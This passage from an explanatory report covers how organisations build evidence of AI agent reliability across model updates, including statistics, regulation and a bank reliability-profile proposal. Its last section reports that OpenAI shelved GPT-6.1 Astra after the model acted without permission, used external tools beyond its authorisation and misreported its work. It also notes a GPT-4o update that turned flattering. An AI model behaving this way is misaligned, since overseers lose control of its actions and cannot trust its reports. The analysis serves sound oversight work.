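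A new model is a much bigger change, but the vendor's history is still some evidence of how it will perform. If someone starts with no opinion and all n updates they see meet their standard, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. After five good updates, that is six in seven, or 86%. This justifies some optimism but is hardly enough to justify skipping the tests. The formula also assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones. Nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and a model trained with a new method may have little in common with its predecessor.

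When a system's model is replaced, earlier evidence about the unchanged parts carries over better. Suppose a bank's payment software blocks any transfer above £500 unless an employee approves it. Tests of that limit remain valid for the new model if it cannot access the money another way. These tests don't show whether payments below £500 go to the right people.

The test contracts and their correct answers are the most valuable things to keep. Most of the £30,000 spent on the first record paid for lawyers' time, and the lawyers don't have to read the contracts again to mark the new version's reviews. If the new version handles all 299 correctly, it has its own 99% record for much less money. This assumes that the contracts still resemble the department's current work and that the vendor has not seen them. If the vendor corrects each failure and resubmits the product until nothing fails,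 the final result shows mainly that the product can handle those 299 contracts.

### Practices that build a record, and their gaps

A system has to stay the same while users collect evidence about it. Using a snapshot is the simplest way to ensure this, but providers eventually retire snapshots. At 20 contracts a week, a record of 2,995 contracts takes almost three years to build, and the snapshot may not last that long. Users without a snapshot can have far less time. In October 2026, one version of GPT-6 Luna lasted 22 days. At the same weekly rate, it would have reviewed about 63 contracts, enough to show 95% reliability at best.

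Change logs tell users when to test again. They can only list changes the provider knows about, and the faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 show how incomplete that knowledge can be. If a log lists every trivial change, customers who retest after each one will soon stop. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests sorting changes into those that void earlier evidence, those that require a partial retest and those that have no effect. However, it is hard to know which group a change belongs in before testing.

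Before a release, providers can run regression tests, which repeat cases that the old version handled correctly. These tests find only the kinds of failure that someone thought to test for. For example, OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, so the update to GPT-4o passed. A test set also becomes less useful as developers adjust the product to pass it, so providers need to keep adding new cases.

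A gradual rollout limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. The provider gives the new version to a small share of users and returns them to the old one if problems appear. But a small trial can miss a rare fault. If the new version handles 50 contracts and has a new fault that affects one contract in a hundred, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 will show it. Even if the fault appears, somebody has to notice it. Users report crashes quickly, but they might not notice a missing renewal clause for years. Going back to the old version also doesn't undo an email or a payment that the new one has sent.

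Incident reports collect the failures that people notice. In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), five Princeton University researchers recommend a system like the one in American aviation, where staff report mistakes anonymously in a standard form. Reports about AI agents would state which aspect of reliability had failed. The researchers mention a New York City government chatbot that gave ten journalists different, incorrect answers to the same question. A report could record this as a failure of consistency. Incident reports are good for finding causes, but calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the runs that went well.

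Many organisations also start by checking everything and reduce the checks as good results accumulate. This makes sense for a stable system, but it slows the discovery of later problems. Suppose the lawyers reach 299 clean contracts and then check only one review in ten. An unannounced update then raises the failure rate to 5%, or one failure a week. On average, the tenth failure will be the first one the lawyers check. The nine they miss cost the company £8,100, and the discovery takes about ten weeks instead of one. The department should therefore go back to checking every review whenever it learns of an update, and otherwise keep checking a random sample to catch problems from updates it doesn't learn of.

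### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 9, they must test against measures and thresholds defined beforehand. The Act does not specify how accurate or consistent a system has to be, or how many trials are enough.

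These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, which include judging whether a person is creditworthy. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The bank's loan system would be in the first group if it operated in the EU. A system that reviews supplier contracts would probably be in neither group.

The Act also requires a new compliance assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

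The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this idea further for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a company that sells software for finding tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. It would specify the test images and the minimum detection rate in advance, and would release the retrained version only if it met that rate.

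Such a plan specifies in advance what evidence an update needs, which makes it harder to lower the standard once the results are known. It works best when the manufacturer controls the changes. A device built on another company's language model would be a poor fit if that company could replace the model at any time, because the manufacturer could not describe the change beforehand.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, and to monitor it in use. As Hsu and colleagues point out, the framework contains no measure, threshold or benchmark, so an organisation can follow it without establishing how reliable a particular agent is. Two more recent NIST publications deal with methods, but neither sets a pass mark. A draft guide from January 2026 covers automated benchmark tests of language models,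 and NIST AI 800-4 describes the difficulties of monitoring systems after deployment, including detecting gradual changes.

The Princeton researchers recommended in March 2026 that NIST standardise tests that use repeated runs and varied conditions, and match reliability requirements to particular uses. Their submission cites industrial safety standards as a model, because these already demand lower failure rates where failures would do more harm. Even under those standards, the evidence can fall short of the requirement. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

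### A proposal for banks

American banks have even less guidance. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies revised their guidance on managing the risks of models but excluded generative and agentic AI. Hsu, a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, and colleagues want to fill this gap with a standard document called an Agent Reliability Profile. Their paper is a working draft dated September 2026 from a project of MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that develops tests for AI.

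A profile contains one claim about one agent as a particular bank has set it up, including its model, scaffold, tools and access rights. It states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls apply to it. One of the paper's examples is an agent that examines alerts about possible money laundering by retail customers. The agent can read case files, analyse transactions, draft a report and recommend a decision, but an analyst must approve the decision. It may not close a case, contact a customer or file a report with the authorities.

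In the example, the bank sets minimum results, called floors, before it runs any tests. The agent must never attempt a forbidden action or invent a fact in a report, and it must recognise cases outside its remit often enough to pass a set threshold. If it misses any floor, the bank cannot issue the profile, however good the agent's average performance. The measures are also kept separate instead of being combined into an overall score.

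There are three levels of evidence. At the lowest, the bank only describes what it believes it has deployed. At the next, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, an independent assessor does so. If some parts of the claim have stronger evidence than others, the whole profile gets the lowest level of any part.

In the paper's examples, a profile lasts one month at most. It also lapses if the bank makes a material change to the model, the tools or the controls. In another example, a vendor releases a new model for an agent that handles payment problems, and the bank suspends the profile until it has tested the agent again.

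The proposal is unusually strict about human approval. If the records show that analysts approve almost everything within seconds, the profile must describe the agent as more independent than the bank's policy says. Banks can also test analysts by planting mistakes, with a safeguard that stops the mistakes from taking effect, and counting how many the analysts catch. The 3/n rule applies here too. An analyst who catches all 20 planted mistakes has shown a catch rate of at least 86%.

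The draft leaves the thresholds blank and lists the number of runs as a question for research. These gaps matter a great deal for a floor such as "no invented facts". An agent that invents a fact in 1% of its reports would get through 50 test cases without doing so 61% of the time, and would then produce about 100 false reports for every 10,000 alerts. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a bank would need almost 3,000 independent cases with no invented facts. Repeating that every month would be expensive, so banks would probably reuse their test cases and accept the assumptions involved.

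The profile had not yet been tried in a real bank, and the paper acknowledges that banks and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. The paper also defines reliability mainly as staying within set limits. An agent could always stay within those limits and still write poor reports, unless the bank included a minimum standard for their quality.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

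OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not always stay within limits. The company had designed it to handle complex tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. Besides misreporting its work, the model sometimes proceeded in internal tests without asking for permission, and Digital Trends reports that it sometimes turned to external tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

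Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). These accounts all rely on Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal.

This overreach is connected to the model's greater skill at finishing difficult tasks. OpenAI had been trying to reduce "model laziness", its term for a model giving up when a task becomes difficult. Persistence makes an agent more useful when a search fails but dangerous when it lacks permission, and Mint describes the decision as a choice between persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions. A test that measured only completed tasks would have counted both kinds of persistence as progress.

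The decision shows that a company can hold back a more capable model because it is less dependable, but not how dependable a model has to be. The press reports don't say how often the model exceeded its authority, how many runs OpenAI made, or whether the company set its standard before it saw the results. Without that information, customers can't tell how close the model came to passing, or how much a later model's release should reassure them.
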